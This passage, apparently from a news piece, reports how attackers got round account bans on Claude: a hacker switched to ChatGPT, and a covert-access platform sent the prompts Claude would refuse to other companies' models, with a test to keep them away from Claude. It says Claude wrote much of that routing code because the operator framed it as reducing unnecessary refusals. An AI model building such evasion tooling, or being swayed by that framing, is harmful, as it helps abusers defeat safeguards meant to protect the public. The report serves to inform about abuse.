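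Stopping someone on Claude does not necessarily stop the attack. The Mexican hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, but Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed some of the collected data.

The clearest example of this comes from biology. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and set the platform to send other companies' models the prompts that Claude would refuse. The platform also had a test that failed if one of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes because the operator had described the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.
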